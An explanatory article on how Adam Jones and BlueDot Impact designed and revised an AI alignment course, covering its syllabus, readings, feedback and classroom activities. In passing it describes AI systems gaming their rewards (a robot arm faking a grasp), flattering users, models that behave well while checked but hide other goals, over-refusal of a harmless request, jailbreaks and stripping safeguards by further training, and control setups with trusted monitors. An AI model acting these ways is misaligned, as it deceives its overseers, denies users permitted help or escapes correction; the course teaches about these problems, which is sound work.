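# How Adam Jones designed BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course

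## The course and its syllabus before 2024

BlueDot Impact is a non-profit in London that runs part-time online courses about risks from new technologies. One of them is an introduction to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people intend. BlueDot called it AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, and later AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF). Other people had largely created the course before Adam Jones led the work on it in 2024. Jones published the reasons for many of that year's changes.

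In 2022 the organisers wanted to teach people about alignment, motivate them to work on it and help them enter the field. They mainly hoped to attract software engineers and students of subjects like mathematics, computer science and physics, who could go on to do technical research. But they expected a quarter to a half of the participants in early 2023 to come from other backgrounds. The course did not teach programming, and participants did not need to know machine learning beforehand, though some statistics and mathematical notation helped. It took about four hours a week, so that people could fit it around a job or a degree.

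### From a reading group to a non-profit

The course was originally intended as onboarding for a reading group in Cambridge that met casually to discuss technical papers on AI safety. Newcomers kept turning up, failing to follow the discussion and not coming back, and the regulars were tired of explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan noticed the problem and started on a curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI.

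Beginners had few alternatives. The usual advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, or to talk to researchers. The forum was unorganized, and beginners could not tell important posts from poorly thought-out ones. Conversations took up researchers' time and suited people confident enough to ask for them.

Erwan tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge and was preparing a larger run there when the pandemic came. Erwan opened applications online instead, and 230 people from around the world applied. *AI Safety Specialist*, a 2024 job advert from BlueDot Impact, dates Ngo's original design to 2021. Jamie Bernardi, a former machine learning engineer, began running the course also in 2021. Bernardi had meant to do safety research at the same time, but demand grew so fast that the courses took over, as Bernardi wrote in *Jamie Bernardi*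 (2023), an article for a Cambridge college magazine. For the 2022 run, the organisers received 450 applications and offered 342 places. Erwan, Bernardi and Will Saunter founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation.

Some researchers who had taught themselves from the original papers and posts thought the course was unnecessary, because anyone serious could do the same. The organisers agreed that a person willing to do that would probably make a good researcher, but said that it took even the best people a lot of time, and that someone working alone might never find the most important material. Other critics feared that teaching people about AGI would inspire some of them to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 one course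 could add little to the attention AGI was already getting. The point about ChatGPT is fair, but it could not have justified launching the course a year or more earlier. The organisers accepted that they had not satisfied everyone.

### How a week worked

In the last version of the curriculum before the 2023 one, Ngo described how the course ran. The organisers put participants in groups of four to six based on how much they already knew about machine learning and safety. BlueDot later called these groups cohorts. Each week had its own package of material, or session. Participants spent about two hours on the core readings and one exercise from a short list, then met their group for an hour and a half. A facilitator who knew the field led the discussion. In early 2022 the organisers paid facilitators $1,000 for eight weeks at two to three hours a week.

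The week on goals and misalignment, for example, had four core readings, which by Ngo's estimates took 90 minutes in total: an article on AI systems that exploit badly written objectives, a paper on agents that learn the wrong goal, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and part of a paper by Ngo. Another dozen readings were optional. One exercise asked participants to design a toy experiment in which an agent would learn the wrong goal. Ngo also supplied discussion prompts, such as how far humans are misaligned with evolution, and told participants not to bother preparing for them. He expected most people to find some of the ideas confusing and saw the discussion as the place to clear them up.

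After these taught weeks, which BlueDot later called the learning phase, participants had about four weeks for their own project, which they presented at a final meeting. When Jones described the course for BlueDot Impact in 2024, cohorts had grown to between five and eight people, but participants still read and did exercises alone before a weekly discussion.

### The syllabus

A paid facilitator on the early 2023 iteration wrote up its syllabus in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, allowing between 80 and 110 minutes of reading and video for each of the seven main weeks. An optional introduction to machine learning came before them. Set beside the two versions from 2022, the list looks like this:

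| Week | Early 2022 | Late 2022 | Early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralisation |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Learning from humans | Task decomposition for scalable oversight |
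| 5 | Decomposing tasks for outer alignment | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight |
| 6 | Other paradigms: interpretability and agent foundations | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 7 | AI governance | Agent foundations, AI governance and careers | AI governance, or agent foundations as an alternative |

Week 1 introduced AGI, roughly an AI system that can do most of what a person can do, including tasks outside its training. In Ngo's late 2022 version, participants also read a summary of a 2020 forecast that estimated how much computing power it would take to train neural networks as large as a human brain. The resulting timeline was "probably within four decades", though highly uncertain. Ngo asked groups not to spend too long on dates, because most of the course did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

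The next two weeks were about what could go wrong. Ngo used a definition of alignment by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Participants then discussed whether "wants" means what people say they want or what they would want after long reflection, and what it could mean for a group. Jones, in *Adam Jones*, a collection of forum comments, preferred a similarly narrow sense of alignment as getting a system to try to do what its creators intend. A system aligned in this sense could serve its creators well and still be bad for the world. Jones thought the broader sense some people use, getting AI to act in humanity's best interests, bundled too many problems together.

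Training can miss even the narrow target in two ways. Outer misalignment, or reward misspecification, means that the developers reward the wrong thing. In one well-known case, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it had grasped it. Inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralisation, means that the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that also earned reward during training. Ngo explained that this can happen because the reward function shapes a system's behaviour during training, but the system does not consult it when acting. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to care about other things that used to go along with that.

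The other half of week 2 covered instrumental convergence, the argument that any wrong goal would probably be dangerous. Staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to seek both. The argument depends on an advanced AI having large-scale goals. In late 2021, a former participant told Ngo that this was simply assumed in the required readings, and that before the course they hadn't considered that an AGI might lack such goals. Ngo agreed and swapped in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that addresses the question. By the end of 2022, the report was optional again.

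By 2023 the course no longer gave "learning from humans" its own week, though the topic included the method that chatbot developers rely on most, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model usually learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The facilitator covered RLHF briefly in week 2, as one answer to the difficulty of writing down a good reward. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces much of the human feedback with the judgements of an AI that applies a list of written principles.

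RLHF works only as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. The 2023 syllabus included two weeks on scalable oversight, or methods that help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Task decomposition, covered in week 4, breaks a hard task into pieces that a person can check. To summarise a novel, for example, a model summarises short passages and then summarises the summaries, so people can judge each step quickly without reading the whole book. The week also included techniques for prompting models to work in steps. A version of GPT-3 solved 99.7% of a benchmark called SCAN with one of these techniques, against 16.2% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Those scores measure how often the model was right, which is different from how easily a person can check its answers. Week 5 covered adversarial techniques, which use AI systems to expose each other's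 faults. In debate, which had been in the syllabus since at least early 2022, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them.

Week 6 covered interpretability. The branch that matters most for the later course is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal representations and computations.

Agent foundations is mostly theoretical research on how powerful goal-directed systems might behave, and draws on mathematics and philosophy. It is closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California. The topic's place in the course was shrinking well before 2024. In early 2022 it took up half of a required week. A year later it was only an alternative to governance, the study of how institutions and rules might steer the development of AI, so participants could finish the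 course without studying it. Some cohorts still chose agent foundations, including one whose facilitator would have preferred governance.

The 2024 course also uses the terms "adversarial robustness" and "machine unlearning". Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave as intended when someone tries to make it fail, for example with a prompt designed to get round its safety training. Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a model after training. Neither topic had its own week in early 2023. The public *Template Session Plans* for 2024 include a full session on RLHF and its AI-feedback variants.

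### Jones's part

Jones joined BlueDot full-time no later than June 2023. One of Jones's first jobs was to build a two-session cybersecurity course for staff, which Jones did to learn how BlueDot's systems worked. BlueDot later published the course. Like AISF, it had participants do reading and exercises before a live session. In the second session, participants flipped a coin to decide which of two methods for classifying threats to read about, then explained it to colleagues who had read about the other.

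In February 2023 the alignment course was still a static web page. BlueDot Impact could not tell whether participants did the readings and kept only patchy attendance records. It later called that iteration's project phase "totally unstructured and not helpful". By the end of the year the team had redesigned the course using research on how people learn. It had also built a video system that recorded attendance and an online platform where participants ticked off each resource.

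It is unknown how much of the redesign was Jones's work. BlueDot credited the team without naming anyone. The better evidence points to Bernardi, BlueDot's AI safety lead, whose main responsibility that autumn, by Bernardi's own account, was still keeping the course content up to date. Jones was on the staff for at least half of the year and may well have contributed, but it would be a mistake to credit Jones with the whole 2023 course.

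The evidence is much firmer from 2024. Bernardi took up a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI that winter, and *Jamie Bernardi*, a profile by the think tank IAPS, says he "previously ran" AISF. In July, *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reviewed the readings, exercises and activities of the March iteration, mainly as notes for improving the next one. BlueDot Impact had already advertised for a specialist to "own and redesign" the course, with a deadline of 4 June, so it did not consider the design settled.

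Jones was still reporting on the course on 30 October 2024, in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024). In a 2025 announcement of new courses, BlueDot Impact listed Jones as a previous Technical AI Specialist and said that Jones had advised the UK government and now worked on safety at Anthropic. Jones therefore left BlueDot Impact between those two publications. At Anthropic, Jones has worked on infrastructure for reinforcement learning and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

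## Choosing the topics and their order

BlueDot Impact ran the alignment course three times in 2024, starting in March, June and October. Each time, participants first discussed where AI might be heading and why alignment is hard, then spent several weeks on technical methods and one week on governance. The last taught session helped them plan a project and a career.

| Session | March | June | October |
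|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning | – | – |
| 1 | AI and the years ahead | AI and the years ahead | AI and the years ahead |
| 2 | What is AI safety? | What is AI alignment? | What is AI alignment? (revised) |
| 3 | RLHF and AI feedback | RLHF and AI feedback | RLHF and AI feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight |
| 5 | Mechanistic interpretability | Robustness, unlearning and control | Robustness, unlearning and control |
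| 6 | Technical governance | Mechanistic interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability |
| 7 | Contributing to the field | Technical governance | Technical governance |
| 8 | First project session | Contributing to the field | Contributing to the field |
| 9 onwards | Projects, to session 11 | Projects, to session 12 | Projects, to session 12 |

The March column follows BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, and the June column follows from the changes BlueDot Impact announced as that iteration began. The October column is less certain because its order comes from an undated BlueDot Impact outline. *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), a blog by someone taking the course late that year, also describes eight weeks of content and four of project work.

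Jones's list of topics the course left out conflicts with this order. Both the June version from BlueDot Impact and the October version list mechanistic interpretability as covered in session 5, but in the June retrospective, Jones discusses interpretability as session 6 and the new robustness material as session 5. The two versions of the list are nearly identical, so "session 5" is almost certainly left over from March.

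### Why the topics came in this order

By March 2024 the course had a full session on RLHF, and misalignment and scalable oversight had each gone from two weeks to one. BlueDot arranged the middle of the course so that each session addressed a problem the previous one had left open. It explained these links in the introductions to the session plans, which are unsigned, so the reasoning may not be Jones's alone.

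The undated outline gives the question for session 3 as "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?" The answer is mostly RLHF. Participants planned how they would use it to train an assistant to follow Wikipedia's style guide, which is about 50,000 words long. They then considered what to do if they couldn't find human raters who knew the guide well, which led them to Constitutional AI, a method that needs fewer human ratings.

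The second half of the session covered the flaws of RLHF. BlueDot Impact gave participants ten problems to choose from and asked why RLHF might cause them. Several come from the limits of human judgement. People may reward an answer that is wrong but looks right, or one that repeats their own opinions. If bad ratings are the cause, the next step is to help people rate better, which was the subject of session 4. Participants studied debate, thought of ways to improve it, and compared it with other methods of scalable oversight.

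Even with better ratings, people rate only what a model does, and a model with different goals could behave well for as long as people are checking. Researchers call this deceptive misalignment. In the introduction to the March interpretability session, BlueDot told participants that RLHF and scalable oversight together could not show whether a model was "truly aligned" or was sycophantic or deceptive, but that studying its internals "might give us more confidence". The cautious wording is appropriate, because interpretability was a possible answer that nobody had shown to work.

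Governance came after the technical methods because those methods mostly help a company make its own models safer. One of the March discussion prompts was why that might not be enough to reduce the overall risk from AI. Participants then argued about policies such as security standards for AI companies, a treaty for tracking AI chips, and a ban on training models 100 times larger than GPT-4.

This order clearly helps beginners, because most of them had used a chatbot and could find faults in a system they knew before they met any proposed remedies. But it also ties the course closely to the way companies train models now. The chain from RLHF to scalable oversight does not account for all ten problems. One of them was jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and another was how easily a little further training can remove safeguards. Better human ratings would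 not obviously fix either one. In March, participants learned about both problems in session 3 but had no later session on what to do about them.

### What changed in June

The first of BlueDot's two changes to the topics for the June iteration was to drop week 0, the introduction to machine learning. Week 0 had readings and exercises but no discussion, and participants were supposed to finish it in the same week as their icebreaker meeting. Jones reported that several people mixed the two up. BlueDot added that week 0 set a bad precedent, because in every other week the reading matched the meeting. A launch event tied to the introduction had also received mixed feedback, partly because people arrived with very different levels of preparation.

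The team moved the essential machine learning into session 1 and pushed some of session 1 into session 2 to keep the reading load even. They also made some of the introductory readings optional, because they realised that participants could follow the rest of the course without them. Beginners still got some help, and the blogger who took the course late in 2024 said the first week opened with "a gentle introduction to neural networks". However, the change added material to session 2, which already had problems.

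The second change was the new session on robustness, unlearning and control. BlueDot Impact said it added the session because adversarial robustness and machine unlearning were active areas of research, participants had asked about them, and the course had covered neither. The team thought both mattered for preventing catastrophic misuse of AI as well as loss of control over it. It also had an administrative reason, since most of BlueDot's courses had eight taught sessions and this one had seven.

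The course already covered AI control in its governance week. Control means arranging how people use a model so that it cannot do serious harm even if it is trying to. For example, a company might have a trusted system check the model's work. In March, a discussion prompt asked what might push a company towards safety or usefulness when a control method involves a trade-off between them. BlueDot thought that this "kind of worked" but that control was "a little out of place" there. The governance week was also too full, so the team was glad to move something out of it.

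BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* lists five core readings for the new session, which take an hour and 40 minutes in total. Two are on adversarial attacks, including a paper on attacks that transfer from one language model to another, two are on unlearning, and one is a paper on control. The outline's question for the week is "Can we prevent oversight methods from being gamed?", which connects the session only loosely to scalable oversight. Most of the readings are about people attacking or misusing a model, so they fit more naturally with the jailbreaks and fragile safeguards of session 3. BlueDot did not mention that gap among its reasons, though the new session partly filled it.

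Jones reported that participants rated every reading and video in the session above 4 out of 5 on average. They disagreed most about the introductory video, which the majority enjoyed but others found too basic. The extra week probably lowered attendance.

Participants saw control as the least relevant of the session's topics, and Jones considered dropping it. Nothing later in the course depended on it, there were few good readings, and people could pick it up fairly easily afterwards. These are sensible reasons to cut a topic from a crowded course, but control fits the argument of the session plans better than its reception suggests. It is a way to stay safe when interpretability has not yet shown whether a model is deceptive. Without it, participants would have learned much more about making models trustworthy than about using one they could not trust. BlueDot seems to have kept control,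 since the undated outline and the list of core readings include it.

The new session also pushed interpretability back a week. In March, many participants said they most enjoyed the interpretability and scalable oversight sessions for their technical depth, while less technical cohorts found the interpretability readings hard. The same split appeared in June, when interpretability had the highest ratings of any session but also drew the most complaints in the end-of-course feedback. Several people suggested spreading it over two sessions. That would have meant adding a ninth week or dropping another topic, and interpretability still has a single session in the outline.

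BlueDot otherwise kept the same topics. The March feedback had been excellent, and BlueDot had only five people. The team replaced some readings and exercises to keep up with three months of progress in the field.

### The weak second session

Session 2 was meant to explain what alignment is and why anyone should worry about it. In June it was the only session whose readings and videos averaged 4 out of 5 or less. Jones also thought it met its learning objectives poorly, and that the objectives were unclear.

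Some facilitators raised a more serious problem with BlueDot, which was that the course might not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. Jones agreed and blamed session 2 in particular. Participants often failed to grasp how much damage such risks could do, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot hoped they would work on. The team had tried to correct this later by steering people's projects, but Jones did not think that had been enough.

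The March session plan helps explain how this could happen. In the first half, participants voted on six statements and discussed their disagreements. The statements included "AIs will compete with humans for resources" and "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", but none directly addressed whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In the second half, participants explained real cases of misalignment to each other and decided whether each was outer or inner misalignment. A participant could do all of this well and still leave thinking that alignment meant fixing odd bugs. Jones wrote that the June session was only a little better than the March one.

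Jones promised "further and more significant changes" for October that would make the focus on catastrophic risk clearer. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* lists seven core readings and videos, which take two hours and ten minutes, including "What risks does AI pose?" and Holden Karnofsky's "How we could stumble into AI catastrophe". It is unclear which of the seven were new in October, but they match what the blogger read late that year, so they are probably close to the revised session.

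The blogger's account is the best evidence of how the new version came across to participants, though it covers only one person. Before the course, the blogger expected AI to take jobs and worried about hacking and weapons, but took comfort in believing that the big AI companies were already working on the problems. The course's message about catastrophe got through to the blogger, whose week 2 entry in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* has the alternative title "Building a case for why we should be worried!" and describes Karnofsky's piece as depressing and "all too realistic".

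The blogger found the opening of Karnofsky's piece over-dramatic. Another reading, by Ajeya Cotra, describes models that might pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing their own. The blogger thought this made the models sound too human and suggested replacing the piece with "something more sober", or adding a list of supporting papers. The blogger's cohort also still struggled with the old classification exercise. They could not decide whether a seemingly simple example was outer or inner misalignment, because they could make a case for both. The blogger concluded that recognising misalignment and dealing with it mattered more than naming the type. If that is right, BlueDot could have spent less time on the exercise with little loss.

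### What the course left out

Eight part-time weeks could not cover the whole field, so Jones gave participants a list of topics the course had left out. BlueDot Impact's October version of the list includes developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure changes during training, and cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems interact. It also includes shard theory, which proposes that a system's behaviour comes from many influences, each active in certain situations, rather than from a single goal. Another topic is technical moral philosophy, the search for goals that would be good for an advanced AI to have. Jones also mentioned two other ways to train a system, by copying people and by inferring their goals from what they do.

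The list also includes research on "model organisms" of misalignment, in which researchers deliberately build deceptive models to study them safely. This omission is more awkward than the others because the course used the possibility of deception to justify studying interpretability, but had no session on the research that tests how deception might arise. The blogger eventually found papers on the mechanisms behind deception and said they made the idea much easier to accept.

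Agent foundations is the only topic on the list that had once been part of the course. It was gone by March 2024, and Jones gives no reason for this in his retrospectives, nor does BlueDot in its explanation of the June changes.

Jones's list contains good reasons to teach agent foundations. Most of the course covered experimental research on today's kind of AI, neural networks trained by gradual adjustment, and future systems might work differently. Alignment researchers also hadn't agreed on a definition of alignment or on the properties an aligned system should have. Agent foundations researchers try to develop ideas that would help with such questions, and Jones called their field "in some ways" the basic science of alignment.

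A commenter on a forum post about course design thought it was quite reasonable for BlueDot to remove conceptual alignment, even though the removal was part of why they were tempted to start a separate course on it. The commenter argued that work on agent foundations is less pressing if advanced AI is coming soon. They also thought that most people on an introductory course would not gain much from a single week on the topic, and that many would wonder why they were studying it. The commenter's own course would have been for people who had already spent months or years reading about AI safety. There is no evidence that Jones shared the commenter's reasons.

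The point about timing counters only part of Jones's case. If advanced AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble current systems, so a change of technology is less of a worry. But the lack of an agreed definition of alignment is a problem however soon advanced AI arrives. The point about beginners is stronger, since one week is very little time for such theoretical research.

Another forum commenter, however, complained that BlueDot had designed the course to send people into experimental work on AI companies' alignment teams. One of the June facilitators suggested that the techniques in the course did not help people understand how to address alignment's fundamental problems, a doubt that Jones reported but did not answer.

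A week on agent foundations might not have satisfied the facilitator either, because the course covered the deeper difficulties mainly in session 2. In that session's later reading list, *Superintelligence* on instrumental convergence, Ngo's *AGI Safety From First Principles* and most of the longer theoretical works are optional. One of the core readings, "Four Background Claims", is by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so participants still read some of the institute's reasons for worry, but they did not study the research it had pursued in response.

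## Choosing readings and building a session

Building the curriculum took BlueDot more time than any other task on the March 2024 iteration. Jones (2024) described the steps in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*: settle the overall structure, write learning objectives for each session, find or write readings that meet them, then develop exercises and activities. A learning objective is something a participant should be able to do by the end of a session. For example, in a 2023 unit on scalable oversight, BlueDot wanted participants to be able to explain how one technique helps, the evidence that it works, and its limitations.

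Objectives like these ruled out many respected papers. The BlueDot Impact team complained in *AI safety articles we would like to exist* that the readings it found were often slightly off topic or too hard for newcomers. Language models were little help with the search, at least in early 2024. They usually invented readings, and the ones with internet access rarely found anything the team didn't already know about.

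Jones found them more useful for writing comprehension questions about the readings. About half of the questions were irrelevant or vague and another 30% were wrong, but he could easily generate many and keep the good fifth.

### Ratings, comments and lead cohorts

Participants rated each reading or video out of five on BlueDot's online platform and could add a written comment. Jones reported that in March, core resources averaged 4.35 from 6,118 ratings, and 91% of these resources averaged more than 4.0. Videos had a higher average, 4.5.

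Even the four least popular resources scored between 3.7 and 3.9. They were an article on the chip maker Nvidia, an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, a guide to getting feedback, and a paper on trends in the computing power used to train AI. Jones removed the Nvidia article, and the team asked the public for better introductions to interpretability. He kept the other two because he had found no substitutes that taught the same points, and he would not drop a reading if that meant losing a learning objective.

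That was sensible, because a rating mostly shows whether someone liked a reading. People can enjoy an article and misunderstand it, and people who have left the course no longer rate readings. Jones partly allowed for this in October 2024, when he counted higher ratings as an improvement only if the readings still met their objectives. The comments also helped explain odd scores. For example, one participant gave a reading "1 star in terms of usefulness to me right now" while calling it good advice.

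Acting on this feedback during the course was laborious. The data did not sync properly with the team's design tools, so Jones regularly exported the ratings and comments to spreadsheets and read through them. He could see much less of how participants did the exercises, because the platform lost many of their answers and some participants started keeping their work elsewhere.

Few of the optional further resources had more than 20 readers, so Jones concluded that the team should spend most of its effort on the core resources. He cautioned that those readers might be the most engaged people on the course, and that others might have read optional material without ticking it off. The first possibility matters more for a course meant to produce researchers, but a better core reading still helps nearly everyone, including those readers.

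The team used ratings to assess the readings and lead cohorts to test the discussions. Lead cohorts were groups that met before the others, so the team could correct a session plan before most people used it. The first lead cohort of the March iteration met on 27 February, five days before the official start. Jones reviewed recordings of several lead cohort sessions. BlueDot Impact changed the plans so often that it told facilitators to wait until just before their own session to copy each one.

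In the activities where participants voted on statements, the lead cohorts agreed too much to have a lively discussion. The team tried out other statements over the week, though Jones still wanted more controversial ones.

### What participants read

The table lists the core readings for the four technical sessions, taken from BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3*, *Unit 4*, *Unit 5* and *Unit 6* pages. The pages are undated, but they include the robustness session, so they are later than the March iteration.

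| Session | Core readings and videos | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and AI feedback | "The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd" (video); "Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback"; "Constitutional AI"; "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" | 2 h 20 min |
| Scalable oversight | "Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?"; "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts"; "AI safety via debate"; "Weak-to-strong generalization" | 1 h 40 min |
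| Robustness, unlearning and control | "Adversarial Machine Learning explained with examples" (video); "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models"; "Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs"; "Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning"; "AI Control" | 1 h 40 min |
| Mechanistic interpretability | "Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability"; "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits"; "Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity"; "A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability"; "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" | 2 h |

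Each list starts with an introductory reading before the harder material. The RLHF and interpretability lists also end with a critical piece, so participants had read objections to the method before the discussion.

The March readings on RLHF were probably similar. *My notes from the AI Alignment Course by BlueDot Impact* is by a participant whose list of weeks matches the March syllabus. Its page on the RLHF session, *Week 3 Reinforcement Learning from Human AI Feedback*, has headings for the first three RLHF readings in the table. The interpretability readings changed much more. The participant's page on that session, *Week 5 Mechanistic Interpretability*, has headings for the introduction that scored 3.7, the piece on circuits, and two long technical papers, "Toy Models of Superposition" and "Towards Monosemanticity".

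### Writing the missing introductions

BlueDot wrote "Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?" itself because it thought there was no good introduction to scalable oversight. According to a participant's notes, the article first explains that people have difficulty judging complex work, so an AI may learn to mislead them into thinking it has done a task correctly, or to agree with them instead of telling the truth. It then defines scalable oversight and goes through the main approaches, beginning with task decomposition.

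Participants liked that they could quickly understand so many concepts from one article. A couple of facilitators were less keen on the accompanying research papers and wanted easier readings. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, made the article a core reading in a 2026 course.

For interpretability, the team first asked other people to write an introduction that a smart high-school student could understand after the first week of the course. BlueDot Impact recommended the existing material but explained why none of it suited newcomers. A well-known glossary had no narrative, so beginners could not tell which terms mattered most. "Toy Models of Superposition" was extremely long and assumed a lot of linear algebra that readers did not strictly need to understand its conclusions. "Zoom In" was four years old and did not clearly explain how the research would help with safety.

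BlueDot also found that about half of the people who read "Zoom In" confused features with circuits. A feature is something a network represents internally, such as a dog's head in an image. A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a computation, such as combining signs of fur, eyes and a snout to detect the head. Many readers thought a circuit was just a feature for a more abstract idea. BlueDot's author often compared a feature to a variable in a computer program and a circuit to a function.

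This is better evidence than a rating because it shows a specific mistake that readers still made after a popular reading. BlueDot kept "Zoom In" in the core list but added its own new introduction before it.

The team also wanted a short article on the problems with RLHF. The "Open Problems" paper was long and did not make clear which problems were most important. In a later course, BlueDot Impact assigned a short piece on this subject and made the Constitutional AI paper optional. Similarly, in *Unit 3* of a shorter course, it kept the scalable oversight article as core reading but made the papers on debate and weak-to-strong generalization optional.

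### The RLHF session, step by step

The March session on RLHF lasted an hour and 50 minutes. Participants had already done the readings and planned how they would use RLHF to build an assistant that follows Wikipedia's manual of style. A reasonable plan would start by training a model on text in the right style. The model would then write several answers to the same request, and raters who knew the manual would choose the one that followed it best. The rest would be ordinary RLHF, with a second model learning from those choices.

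After 20 minutes on open questions and a recap of Constitutional AI, participants had four minutes to write down their plan again without notes. This made them recall the process as a series of steps and showed them where they were unsure. It also showed how much the method depends on the raters.

Participants then considered in pairs what would go wrong if nobody available knew the manual very well. A rater who has forgotten a rule might choose whichever answer reads more smoothly, and the second model would then learn to reward the mistake. BlueDot Impact asked participants to look for a solution using only people before turning to AI. For example, each rater could learn one chapter of the manual and judge only the answers it covers.

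They applied Constitutional AI only after this, with the manual's rules as the principles an AI would use to compare answers. Pairs with extra time also considered the method's supervised stage, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, then trains on the improved versions. BlueDot warned facilitators that this part often confused people and told them to drop in on the pairs to help.

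The Wikipedia example teaches the mechanics well because the written principles already exist, but it also obscures the hard question of who should write the principles when people disagree about them. The blogger who took the course in late 2024 reached that question anyway. In the week 3 entry of *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, the blogger was pleased to learn that Anthropic already used the method for its model Claude, but decided during the cohort's discussions that the source of the principles mattered more than the method and was much harder to settle.

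In the second half, participants each chose one of the ten RLHF problems, guessed its cause and decided whether it was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or neither. If a chatbot repeats its user's opinions because raters preferred answers that agreed with them, the reward was wrong, so the problem is outer misalignment. In another of the problems, a model refused to tell someone where to get coke because it confused cola with cocaine. That might be outer misalignment, if raters rewarded refusals too freely, or inner misalignment, if they rated sensibly but the model learned too broad a rule. Neither label fits well when someone removes a model's safeguards with further training, since the original training may have worked as intended.

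Participants explained their reasoning to a partner, who looked for other explanations. They then changed partners and discussed how to fix the problems. After that, each person chose one of these problems and spent seven minutes trying to reproduce it in a real chatbot. In March 2024, BlueDot could reproduce eight of the ten problems with ChatGPT 3.5. The exceptions were removing the model's safeguards and getting it to declare its love for the user.

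Jones reported that most participants found the test engaging and often said they had learned something from it. It let them see for themselves what a list of complaints about RLHF described. However, the test could show only that a problem existed. Participants could not check their diagnosis of its cause, because they could not see what the raters had rewarded or compare the chatbot with the same model before RLHF. A made-up answer, for instance, might come more from the model's earlier training on internet text than from anything the raters did.

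BlueDot Impact was not satisfied with the result either. It called its teaching on the limits of RLHF "a bit fragmented" and said that people were often still slightly confused afterwards. This is not surprising, because the session required four different kinds of thinking in under two hours, and the reading for the hardest of them was a long and poorly prioritised paper.

### Other discussion activities

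Session 4 asked participants to improve debate as a method of oversight. They spent four minutes listing changes, such as letting the judge ask questions during the debate, then discussed with a partner how to test the best ideas and when they might fail. Jones found that questions like "how could you improve this?" led to better discussions than asking why a technique might be inadequate or whether it was good. Someone who proposes a change has to understand the weakness it is meant to fix, and has something to defend.

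In the second half of that session, participants did an activity Jones called teach-swap-explain. Before the meeting, each participant researched one approach to scalable oversight. In the session, they paired up with someone who had researched a different approach. One partner taught their approach to the other for seven minutes without notes, then they swapped roles. Back in the full group, each participant explained what their partner had taught them, and the partner corrected any mistakes. This gave people a reason to prepare properly and quickly exposed gaps in their understanding.

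The activity was consistently among participants' favourites, though it went badly when someone had not prepared. The course used it in three of the seven March sessions. A couple of participants in June found the plans repetitive by the end, but Jones kept the format because it taught the material well and few people had complained. His decision seems right for a course with only eight taught meetings.

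The first session had a role-play instead. In the scenario, a secretive company was about to release an AI that could do many remote jobs, and the cohort had 24 hours to decide what to do. Later in the scenario, North Korea stole the model. Some participants doubted this was realistic, so the team revised the scenario and gave facilitators more help with questions.

In the interpretability session, participants browsed features that Anthropic had found inside a small language model. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic had used a technique called dictionary learning to separate the features. Participants spent seven minutes looking at the text that most strongly activated each feature, searching for something interesting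 or for an interpretation by Anthropic that seemed wrong or incomplete. This let people without programming skills inspect real research data and question a researcher's interpretation of it. Some got lost in the interface at first, but most of the confusion went away after BlueDot added guidance and reordered the activities.

### Depth and access

In the June results, interpretability had the highest ratings of any session and also the most complaints. The ratings were for individual readings, while the complaints came from the end-of-course feedback. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because people who gave up on a hard paper may never have rated it, and others may have valued a reading but still found it very tricky. The high average does not show that the session worked for beginners.

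Jones had already considered the difficulty of the readings in March. Nearly all the very low ratings came from people who found a reading too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers, and sometimes both groups complained about the same reading. Jones took this as a sign that the course had "struck the right balance" and decided not to split it by technical skill.

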